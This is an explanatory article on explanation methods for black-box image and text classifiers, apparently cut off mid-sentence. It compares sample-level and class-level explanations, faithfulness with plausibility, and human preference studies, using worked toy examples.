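# Class-level and sample-level explanations of black-box classifiers, and what human preference studies show about them

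## Black-box classifiers and what an explanation claims about them

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the output of trained machine-learning models understandable to people. Much of it concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs by the kind of bird in them or loan applications by whether the applicant is likely to repay. A modern classifier learns its rule from labelled examples and stores it in millions of numerical weights, which people can't interpret directly as reasons for a prediction. Some explanation methods try to show why one particular input got its label, while others try to show what the classifier responds to whenever it predicts a given class. Researchers often choose between methods by showing people the explanations and asking which they prefer.

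A classifier is a function from inputs to one score per class. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) writes it as $\phi: \mathcal{X} \to [0,1]^C$, where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible inputs and $C$ is the number of classes. Given a photograph of a duck, a classifier with two classes might return 0.91 for "waterbird" and 0.09 for "landbird". The label is the class with the highest score. Most explanation methods work on the score because it changes slightly whenever the input changes slightly, while the label changes only when another class gets the highest score.

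### Levels of access

What an outsider can learn about a classifier depends on which parts of it they can inspect. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a scale from software testing to describe this access. With black-box access, a person can submit inputs of their own design and study the outputs. White-box access opens up the whole system, including its weights and gradients (a gradient gives the rate at which a score changes as each pixel, or each weight, changes). Grey-box access covers the partial cases in between. Training data is not on this scale. The paper classes it as "outside-the-box" access, along with source code and documentation, and a person can have either the data or the weights without the other.

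Researchers differ on whether black-box access includes output probabilities. Casper and colleagues count a neural network's sampling probabilities as grey-box information, whereas Carnemolla and colleagues treat output probabilities as exactly what a strict black box provides. The second convention better fits an image classifier behind a commercial interface, since the customer receives the class scores.

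The word "black-box" in a paper's title does not reliably show what its method needs. Some researchers use it for a model that people cannot understand, and others for a model whose internals they cannot access. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses the first sense. Its method traces a prediction to the training examples most responsible for it, which requires gradients, products involving the second derivatives of the training loss, and the training set. The term "data-free" can also mislead. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a method that needs no training images but still propagates gradients through the classifier. *UNBOX*, by an overlapping team, performs a similar task using only the classifier's scores.

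The opposite confusion also occurs. The *UNBOX* paper lists LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used explanation methods, among those that cannot run on a black box. This seems inconsistent with how they work on images. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) presents a variant of SHAP that masks parts of an image, runs the classifier on the masked copies and computes each region's contribution from the resulting scores. This variant uses no gradients, and 100 to 1,000 such runs are enough.

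Anyone who can see only a classifier's outputs has to choose which inputs to submit, because there are far too many to try them all. Casper and colleagues point out that this choice can bias the conclusions.

### Explanations built after the prediction

*When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes post-hoc explanation as a separate procedure that takes a trained model as given and explains a prediction after the model has made it. The alternative is to build a model that people can understand from the start. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against assuming that a model is interpretable because it was designed to be. Researchers had treated attention mechanisms, which weight the words of a text as a model processes it, as interpretable by design until later work cast doubt on whether the weights reflect how the model reaches its output.

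Post-hoc explanations come in several forms:

- A heat-map, or saliency mask, highlights the pixels or words mainly responsible for an outcome, as *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025) defines it; where each part carries a number for its contribution to the score, that number is an attribution.
- An explanation by example presents similar cases, such as a typical member of the class or the training images that most influenced the prediction.
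- A counterfactual explanation presents an altered input, changed as little as possible, that would have received a different prediction.
- A rule states a condition under which the prediction holds, like the if-then rules called anchors that *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes.
- A concept-based explanation measures how strongly a prediction depends on an idea people can name, such as stripes, which researchers define by collecting example images; *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes the best-known version.
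- A text explanation puts the reason into words, either as sentences or as a list of descriptors, short phrases offered as names for what the classifier responds to.

### What the claim is about

In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue that a post-hoc explanation is simply a statistic of a function. It takes the model, a distribution of data and possibly one particular input, and returns a short list of numbers, much as an average reduces a dataset to one number. SHAP values fit this definition, but so does the model's error rate, which would not normally be called an explanation. On their view, someone still has to establish whether a given statistic is faithful to the model or useful to anyone.

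The statistic starts to explain something once a person reads it as a claim, for instance that the lake in this photograph raised the score more than the bird did. A claim of that kind is true or false, and it has an object. Waterbirds, a standard research dataset, makes the possible objects easy to see. Its pictures pair types of bird with backgrounds, land or water, so that the background usually gives the answer away. Water is then a spurious cue: a feature that goes with the class in the training data without defining it. Someone studying a classifier trained on these pictures might claim any of the following:

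| Claim | Object | Name |
|---|---|---|
| This photograph scored high for "waterbird" because of the lake | One prediction | Sample-level (or local) explanation |
| The classifier responds to water when it predicts "waterbird" | One class | Class-level explanation |
| The classifier relies on backgrounds throughout | The whole model | Global explanation |

An explanation can be true of a class but false of a particular sample. A classifier may label a duck on a lawn "waterbird" because of its bill, even if water drives most "waterbird" predictions. Published usage blurs the distinction between class-level and global explanations. *DEXTER* and *UNBOX* are both called global explanation methods, though each explains one class at a time.

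The form of an explanation limits which inputs its claim covers. Bordt and colleagues note that a counterfactual applies to a single data point and may not show what would change the prediction for another, while an anchor covers only a region of the inputs. People also want different explanations for different purposes. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) suggest that someone seeking a justification for one decision, such as a rejected loan, needs a local explanation, while a search for bias or scientific understanding calls for general patterns.

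In the United States, a creditor who turns down a loan applicant must send a notice giving the principal reasons, and lenders now use models whose basis for a decision is not obvious even to the lenders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read both the regulation and its purpose as requiring that the stated reasons accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision. Such a notice is a sample-level explanation, and on this reading it breaks the rule if its reasons are false, even if they sound sensible.

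### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two qualities that papers on explanation often conflate, though an explanation can have either one without the other. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a system has an extra component that writes a sentence justifying each prediction. Its sentences will sound right because it was trained to imitate justifications written by people, but nothing ties them to the computation that produced the label. The reverse is also possible. If an image classifier had learned to recognise horse pictures by a copyright tag that happened to appear on them, a heat-map with one bright patch over the tag would be faithful, but a viewer who expected the horse to light up would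 probably think the map was broken.

Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

"Reasoning process" is an awkward phrase for a black box, because nobody can observe its reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg concede that the field has no agreed account of what a model's reasoning process is. Shanklin and colleagues speak of accurately representing the model's behaviour for a particular input, which is the only version anyone can check with access to outputs alone. But two classifiers with different internal workings could return identical scores on every input anyone tries, and then no experiment on the outputs could determine which of the two an explanation describes.

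Even the behavioural version is ambiguous. It can mean that the highlighted part is sufficient for the prediction or that the prediction depends on it. Suppose a classifier gives a high "waterbird" score to any picture containing either water or webbed feet, and an explanation of one photograph with both highlights only the water. If everything except the water is removed, the score stays high, so the water is sufficient. If only the water is removed, the score still stays high because of the feet, so the prediction does not depend on the water. The explanation is therefore faithful in the first sense but not the second. Shanklin and colleagues prove that standard formulas for sufficiency and dependence can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Bordt and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in attribution methods. These methods are all meant to identify the important features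 but return very different answers, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

An explanation is also shorter than what it explains, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore expect that researchers will be able to find a counterexample to almost any method. They think it is more productive to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask how far a method can be trusted for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

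*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) examines a recent technique in which one network describes a language model's internal state in English and a second network rebuilds the state from that description. The description counts as a success if the rebuilt state is close to the original. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can carry enough information to identify a state while misdescribing what the state does. They want the test to be independent of the explanation, and they cite an experiment on a model that was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An analysis suggested that an internal "Texas" feature led to the answer "Austin". The experimenters then ran a test that could have shown the analysis to be wrong. They replaced the "Texas" feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

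### Why researchers bring people in

Explanations are meant for people to read, so it makes sense to ask people about them even if faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and whether something is understandable depends on the people reading it. They do not think every system needs explaining. Machines have long sorted letters by postal code without giving reasons. Explanations are needed when nobody has managed to specify everything that matters. For example, a lender may want a "fair" classifier but be unable to fully define fairness, so a person has to look at the classifier's reasons and judge them.

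"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" sorts evaluations of explanations into three kinds. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations in a real task with the people who do it, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task, so that researchers can recruit laypeople cheaply and control the conditions. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and instead approximates quality with a formula, for example one that scores an explanation higher when it mentions fewer features.

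Automated measures of explanation quality are easy to compute, but they may not track anything a reader cares about. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 user studies, points out that these measures are not guaranteed to agree with human preferences. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) adds that counterfactuals tuned to change as few features as possible often fail to give advice that people can act on. It also acknowledges that human studies are expensive and hard to reproduce, and tests whether multimodal language models could stand in for participants, as a complement to user testing.

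Testing explanations on real tasks comes closest to measuring whether they serve their purpose, but success on a task does not show that an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights reflected how the model reached its predictions.

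Estimates of how often explainable AI researchers involve people in their evaluations vary widely. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned human evaluation in their titles or abstracts, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had carried one out. The search would miss papers that ran a human study but didn't use those terms in the title or abstract, so the true share is probably higher. In an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, the share was one in five.

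Many of the existing studies are preference studies, in which people rank, rate or choose between explanations. These are human-grounded evaluations. Doshi-Velez and Kim list the simplest form, a forced choice between two explanations, alongside a harder task in which people predict the model's output from an explanation and an input. Performance on that task measures simulatability.

For *ShapBPT*, Rashid and colleagues asked twenty graduate students to rank heat-maps from four unnamed methods, from most to least helpful, for each of four images. The *ShapBPT* map came first in 41 of the 80 rankings. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study of concept bottleneck models, which score an image on named concepts and compute the class from those scores. Participants, mostly students, compared explanations two at a time and could call a pair equally good or equally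 bad. Three people judged each of 900 comparisons, and all three agreed on 31.4% of them.

The students in the *ShapBPT* study said they liked the winning maps for being crisp, with little noise or blur. Those are properties of the picture. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgements of an explanation's quality measure plausibility, since a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

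## Explanations of a single input

Let $x$ be a photograph and $f(x)$ its score for one class, such as "waterbird". Saying that the lake raised this score means comparing $f(x)$ with the score of another picture without the lake. A sample-level explanation is therefore incomplete until it specifies the alternatives to $x$. Whether it is true depends only on the classifier's behaviour on $x$ and those alternatives.

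The choice of alternative inputs used to compute a heat-map can change the result, but readers rarely see what they were. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a small example. A model multiplies its two inputs, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, and the input to explain is $(1, 1)$, with output 1. Integrated Gradients, a common attribution method, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. If the reference is $(0, 0)$, each input gets half the credit. If the reference is $(1, 0)$, the second input gets all of it, because the first never changes along the line. The paper concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that researchers should report those assumptions alongside the heat-map.

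### Removing parts of the input

A toy classifier responds to only two features, a water background and a long bill. Its "waterbird" score is 0.90 for a picture with only the water, 0.60 with only the bill, 0.99 with both and 0.05 with neither. It labels a picture "waterbird" if the score is above 0.5.

The most direct way to explain one of these scores is to remove part of the picture and record how far the score falls. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes moving a grey square across a photograph and recording the probability of the correct class. The procedure needs only black-box access. For the toy classifier, removing the water means putting the bird on land, and removing the bill means replacing it with a short one.

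| Photograph | Score | Drop when the water goes | Drop when the bill goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, short bill | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Land, long bill | 0.60 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Water, long bill | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Land, short bill | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

For the long-billed bird on land, the bill gets 0.55 and the water gets 0, since there is no water to remove.

The long-billed bird on water is harder to explain. The score drops from removing each feature alone add up to 0.48, and neither removal changes the label, but removing both features lowers the score by 0.94. Each feature makes up for the loss of the other, so removing them one at a time understates their combined effect.

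*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 published methods are variations on this procedure. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they measure and how they summarise the results. Measuring the model's score for one input gives a sample-level explanation, while measuring its error over a whole dataset gives a global one.

A feature can be "removed" in several ways. Covering part of an image with a grey square gives the classifier a picture unlike those it learned from. Covert and colleagues favour replacing the feature with values that typically accompany the rest of the input, and argue that only this approach is consistent with the axioms of probability.

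This makes a large difference on the toy classifier. Suppose that 95% of the long-billed birds in the data appear on water. If someone cuts the water out of the third photograph and fills the gap with backgrounds typical of long-billed birds, most of the replacements will be water again, and the average score will be about 0.97. The measured effect of the water then falls from 0.39 to 0.02. The first figure is more useful for finding spurious cues, because the second shrinks as water and long bills appear together more often in the data, even if the classifier relies on the water just as much.

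### Gradients

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed to explain a prediction by the gradient of the class probability $p$ at the input $x_0$:

$$\eta_p(x_0) = \nabla p(x)\big|_{x = x_0}$$

The result has one number per feature. A positive number means that raising the feature slightly would raise the probability, and its size gives the strength of the effect. The alternatives here are inputs that differ from $x_0$ by a vanishingly small amount.

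They tried the idea on a standard dataset of 150 iris flowers, with a classifier that separates one species, *Iris versicolor*, from two others. According to the explanations, an *Iris setosa* differs from *versicolor* because its petals are smaller, and an *Iris virginica* because its petals are larger. Each explanation is correct for its species, but averaging them could cancel the two effects and make petal size look unimportant.

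Computing a gradient normally requires more than black-box access. When only the labels are available, Baehrens and colleagues suggest training a smooth imitation of the classifier and differentiating that instead. The original can label any number of new inputs, so training data for the imitation is unlimited. The explanation describes the imitation, so it is accurate for the original classifier only to the extent that the two match.

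Unlike removal effects, gradients measure how sensitive the score is to a feature, which is a poor stand-in for how much the feature contributed. Suppose the toy classifier accepts pictures in which the water is partly faded in, and the score rises in proportion. For the long-billed bird on land, the gradient is 0.55 for the bill and 0.39 for the water. The photograph contains no water, but adding some would raise the score. Conversely, if the score is flat around an input, the gradient is zero for every feature, even those whose removal would change the label.

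### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. For an image it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the score.
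4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which patches are present, using no more than a set number of patches.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the model $g$, from a family $G$ of simple models, that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

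where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the list of patches present in it and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. The weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x, z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between the copy and the original grows. LIME uses only the classifier's outputs.

The width $\sigma$ of this weighting affects the coefficients. The third toy photograph has four versions: intact, without the water, without the bill and without either. If all four count equally, the best linear fit gives the water a coefficient of 0.62 and the bill 0.32. If a version's weight halves with each part removed, the coefficients are 0.54 and 0.24. As the weighting narrows further, they approach 0.39 and 0.09, the effects of removing each part alone. A user who sees only the final heat-map cannot tell which weighting produced it.

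Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. No selection of patches can explain some behaviour, such as a model labelling sepia-toned photographs "retro". A linear model may also fit badly even close to the input, although the quality of the fit can be measured and reported to the user with the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that an explanation that holds around one input may not hold elsewhere. In one of their examples, a classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one message, LIME attributed the prediction to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. To show that the problem extended beyond that message, they examined the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

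### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to divide a model's output among its input features and named the result SHAP. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ parts of the input and $v(S)$ the score when only the parts in $S$ are present. The attribution to part $i$ is

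$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the gain from adding part $i$ to the parts in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$ when the parts are added in random order. The attribution is therefore the average gain from adding part $i$ over all possible orders.

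Two parts can be added in only two orders. In the third toy photograph, water raises the score by 0.85 if added first (from 0.05 to 0.90) and by 0.39 if added second (from 0.60 to 0.99), for an average of 0.62. The bill raises it by 0.55 if added first and by 0.09 if added second, for an average of 0.32. The two averages sum to 0.94, which is the difference between the score with both parts and the score with neither.

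Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that give each part a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have three properties. First, the attributions plus a fixed starting value equal the score. Second, a part that is missing from the input gets zero. Third, if the model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall. LIME does not guarantee the first property; in the toy example, its fit with equal weights predicts 1.105 for a photograph whose score is 0.99.

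The proof takes $v$ as given, so it does not settle which attribution is right, though it is sometimes read that way. The user must still choose how to compute the score with a part missing, and both ways of removing the water from the third photograph satisfy the theorem. Sarpong and Commey think the choice of $v$ is often the most consequential one in the method.

Computing exact Shapley values for $d$ parts requires running the classifier on all $2^d$ combinations, which is generally infeasible above about 20 parts. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, runs the classifier on a sample of combinations and fits a linear model to the scores, as LIME does. It weights the combinations so that fitting the model to all of them would give exactly the Shapley values. It requires only the classifier's outputs and reference values to replace the missing parts.

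Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison in which attribution methods disagreed. Across six methods and four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Anchors

An anchor is an if-then rule that $x$ satisfies. Its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule, and its precision is the share of those inputs that get the same label as $x$. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which introduced anchors, looks for the shortest rule with high precision. The version that *MAnchors* (2025) describes returns the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision very probably exceeds a chosen threshold. For one positive prediction about a text, *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) gives an anchor of four words with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12.

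Finding an anchor requires only the classifier's labels and a supply of altered inputs, but the result depends on which altered inputs are used. For the third toy photograph, "has water" and "has a long bill" are both anchors with perfect precision, because either feature keeps the score above 0.5. The search will return whichever is more common among the altered inputs, even though the water changes the score much more than the bill does.

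### Counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed to explain a decision by the smallest change that would have reversed it. Their example is an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. To find such a change, they search for an altered input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

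where $y'$ is the desired output and $d$ is a measure of distance. As $\lambda$ grows, the search has to get closer to the desired output, and $d$ keeps the change small.

The measure of distance largely determines the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. One Black student had a grade average of 3.3, an exam score of 28 and a predicted result well below the mean. With ordinary squared distance, the nearest counterfactual with a predicted result at the mean was a white student with a grade average of 5.3 and an exam score of 28.9. When they scaled each feature by how much it typically varies, the counterfactual student was again white, but the grade average stayed at 3.3 and the exam score rose to 33.5.

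Race changes in both answers, which is evidence that the prediction depends on race. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual in which race stays the same doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts the decision depends on.

Despite the paper's title, its experiments used a gradient-based optimiser. Checking a counterfactual requires much less access to the model than finding one, since anyone can submit the altered input and see whether the output changes.

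Counterfactuals are more problematic for images. The smallest edit that changes a photograph's label is often invisible to people, and researchers usually study such edits as attacks on classifiers. Wachter and colleagues say that a counterfactual should be a possible input as well as close to the original. They also say that counterfactuals will not be reliable explanations for images until researchers can better characterise what real images look like.

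### Several sufficient explanations

In the toy photograph with both water and a long bill, either feature alone is enough for the label, so "because of the water" and "because of the bill" are both true in that sense.

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, found that an image usually has more than one explanation. They define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that gets the original label when a masking colour covers everything else. Their tool, MULTEX, searches for several such sets using only the classifier's outputs. On ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, it found more than one non-overlapping explanation for 3,590 of 3,923 images. In a photograph labelled "racket", two of the explanations included part of a tennis racket. A third was a piece of the player's shorts, which got the same label with slightly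 higher confidence. Someone who saw only one of the first two would have had no reason to suspect that the shorts alone could produce the label.

Some of these explanations have very low scores. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) show a washbasin that ResNet50 recognised with a confidence of 0.6, but the sufficient set of pixels kept the label with a confidence of only 0.04. When Chockler and colleagues required each explanation to retain at least 90% of the original confidence, the number of images with more than one explanation fell to 1,871. The same requirement would leave the toy photograph with one explanation, since the water alone scores 0.90 and the bill alone scores 0.60.

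Whether a set of pixels is sufficient also depends on what surrounds it. Kelly and Chockler found a set that was sufficient for the label "ladybug" when the rest of the photograph was masked. Uncovering at most 20 more pixels changed the label to a kind of newt, although the full photograph was labeled "ladybug". *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) describes such a set as sufficient "against the provided baseline".

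We can get a fuller answer by also requiring the pixels to be necessary, so that covering them changes the label. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) calls a minimal set that passes both tests "complete". For the toy photograph, the complete explanation is the water and the bill together.

### Compared with which class?

The toy classifier has only two classes, so evidence for "waterbird" is automatically evidence against "landbird". With more classes, a part of the image can support several of them. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues) discusses a photograph of a screwdriver that a classifier scored 0.49 for "screwdriver" and 0.38 for "syringe". Separate heat-maps for the two classes were almost identical. They showed where the object was but not what favoured one label over the other.

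A contrastive explanation accounts for one class relative to specified competing classes. Xie and colleagues take the heat-map for one class, subtract the maps for its competitors and keep the positive differences. In the resulting maps, the handle stood out for "screwdriver" and the shaft for "syringe". How much access to the model this requires depends on the method that produced the original maps. LIME needs only the model's outputs, while other methods need gradients.

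The heat-map changes with the competing class that the label is compared with, so viewers have to guess the comparison if the competing class isn't named. In a photograph of several instruments, the top label was "cello", followed by "acoustic guitar", "banjo", "violin" and "electric guitar". The evidence for "cello" and "violin" over the guitars and the banjo was the whole right-hand side of the picture, where the cello was. The evidence for "cello" over "violin" alone was the bottom of the cello's body. Other researchers have used the runner-up, all other classes together, or a class that the user picks as the competitor.

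*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts heat-maps by whether a competing class is specified and by how broad the explained category is. In this taxonomy, "Why husky?" calls for a class-level explanation and "Why dog?" for a group-level one. "Class-level" here means that the category is narrow, not that the explanation covers many inputs. Each heat-map is a function of the class $c$ and the image $x$, written $M_c = \mathcal{E}(x, c)$, so a map for "husky" still explains one photograph. If it highlights the dog's blue eyes, for example, a husky photographed with its eyes shut would need a different map.

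## Explanations of how a classifier treats a whole class

A class-level explanation covers many inputs, so its truth depends on which inputs count as the class. Suppose the toy classifier has labelled 100 photographs "waterbird":

| Photograph | Number | Score | Drop when the water goes | Drop when the bill goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, short bill | 70 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Water, long bill | 20 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
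| Land, long bill | 10 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Mean of all 100 | | 0.888 | 0.673 | 0.073 |

At least four kinds of claim are treated as class-level explanations: the average attribution across the class's members, the input that scores highest for the class, a condition that guarantees the label, and a set of typical members. All four can be correct and still give a reader different ideas of what the classifier responds to.

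### Average attributions

Let $\hat{y}(x)$ be the label that the classifier gives to $x$, and let $P_c$ be the set of inputs in a dataset that it labels $c$. If $a_i(x)$ is the attribution to feature $i$, the class average is

$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{|P_c|} \sum_{x \in P_c} a_i(x)$$

With removal effects as the attributions, the averages are 0.673 for water and 0.073 for the bill. On average over the 100 photographs, then, the classifier relies on water about nine times as much as on the bill. This is not true of the 10 long-billed birds on land, whose label depends entirely on the bill.

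The average also changes if it covers the true members of the class instead of the predicted ones. Suppose 30 of the 70 short-billed birds on water are really landbirds, and the classifier missed 10 real waterbirds with short bills because they were standing on land. Over the 80 real waterbirds, the averages are 0.52 for water and 0.09 for the bill. These averages leave out the 30 landbirds that the classifier mistook for waterbirds because of the water, and those are the pictures someone looking for spurious cues most needs to see.

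Another choice is how to count images that lack a feature. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, divide each image into named parts, such as "eyes" or "mane", and average the heat-map within each part. They then average each part's score across images in two ways. "Absolute" aggregation counts a missing part as zero, while "relative" aggregation averages only over the images that contain the part. For the toy class, switching from absolute to relative raises the water's average from 0.673 to 0.748 and the bill's from 0.073 to 0.243, so the water looks about three times as important as the bill instead of about nine times.

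To test whether their averages could expose a spurious cue, Hinns and Martens trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put watermarks on some of the zebra pictures. The watermark stood out in the averages once 15% of the zebras in the training data had one. Test accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25%, so accuracy alone would have revealed the problem later. But they computed these averages on test images that all had watermarks. Absolute aggregation would have ranked the watermark lower in a collection where few images had one. They acknowledge that this kind of average can hide rare cases, and they report the relative figure and the number of images beside it.

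Averages can also hide a feature that matters in every picture. Suppose another classifier responds to reeds. In 50 of its 100 "waterbird" photographs, the reeds raise the score from 0.70 to 0.90. In the other 50 they cover the bird's bill and lower the score from 0.90 to 0.70. The average effect is

$$\frac{50 \times 0.20 + 50 \times (-0.20)}{100} = 0$$

although removing the reeds would change every score by 0.20.

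Averaging absolute values gives 0.20, but then the reader can't tell whether reeds help or hurt. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) pools word weights from thousands of documents by predicted class. It considers using absolute values but finds this mostly unnecessary within a single document, where a word's weights usually have the same sign. Absolute values also make noise look important. If a feature has no effect but the attribution method is off by 0.05 in either direction, the signed errors average about zero, while the absolute errors average 0.05.

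A better solution is to average only over inputs that the classifier treats alike. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements between global attribution methods to interactions and dependencies between features, and splits the inputs into regions where both are weak. In the toy class, the three kinds of photograph are such regions, because the effects are identical within each.

An average of attributions over one class can still contain information about other classes. *VARSHAP* (2025) points out that SHAP methods typically simulate a missing feature by drawing replacement values from the entire dataset, so an attribution for one input can partly reflect the classifier's average behaviour on other inputs.

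### The highest-scoring input

Activation maximisation searches for the input

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} f_c(x)$$

where $f_c(x)$ is the score for class $c$. This claim doesn't average over any photographs. It compares all the inputs that the search can generate, and the winner may look like nothing in the dataset. Systems such as *DEXTER* and *UNBOX* use this kind of search to generate descriptions of a class.

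The toy classifier's highest-scoring picture has both water and a long bill, but only 20 of the 100 photographs have both. The picture also shows both cues equally prominently, although a long bill adds only 0.09 to the score of a bird on water.

The picture also doesn't show whether the classifier needs both cues. A stricter classifier that scores 0.99 when both are present and 0.05 otherwise would have the same highest-scoring picture, but it would reject 80 of the 100 photographs. We can tell the two classifiers apart by removing one cue at a time from the picture. The toy classifier's score falls to 0.60 without the water and 0.90 without the bill, while the stricter classifier's score falls to 0.05 in both cases.

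### Conditions that secure the label

A rule $A$ secures the label $c$ with precision $\tau$ if

$$\Pr\big(\hat{y}(x) = c \mid A(x)\big) \geq \tau$$

The probability is over all inputs that satisfy the rule, including any that the classifier labels differently, because only those could refute the rule. Anchors are rules of this form, although the search for an anchor starts from a single input.

Both toy anchors have perfect precision, but "has water" holds for only 90 of the 100 photographs and "has a long bill" for only 30. The rule "has water or a long bill" holds for all 100. Precision doesn't measure what share of the class satisfies a rule, so an explanation needs to report that share as well.

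High precision also doesn't show that every condition in the rule affects the classifier's prediction. The rule "has water and a blue sky" has perfect precision too, even though the classifier doesn't use the sky.

### Typical members

Explanations by example can describe a class through a few of its members. One way to choose them is to minimise the total distance from each member to the nearest example:

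$$S^* = \arg\min_{S \subset P_c,\; |S| = m}\; \sum_{x \in P_c} \min_{s \in S} d(x, s)$$

Here $m$ is the number of examples, and the population is again the predicted members of the class. Let $d$ be the number of features that differ between two toy photographs. The best single example is then a short-billed bird on water. The best pair adds a long-billed bird on water. A bird on land is included only when $m$ is at least 3.

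These examples show what the class looks like, but viewers have to guess which features led the classifier to label them that way. If most of the photographs were taken in sunshine, the typical members would probably be sunny, whether or not the classifier responded to light. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that labels a cat "carnivore", with a training picture of a tiger as the explanation. A viewer might infer that the classifier recognises the cat family or that it responds to stripes. These guesses lead to different predictions about how it would label a striped animal that isn't a cat.

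### Global probabilistic relevance

Average attributions measure changes in a score. Another approach measures how well a few features settle the label. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, start with a single input $x$ and a set of features $K$. They keep the features in $K$ as they are in $x$, draw the others at random from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and ask how often the label stays the same:

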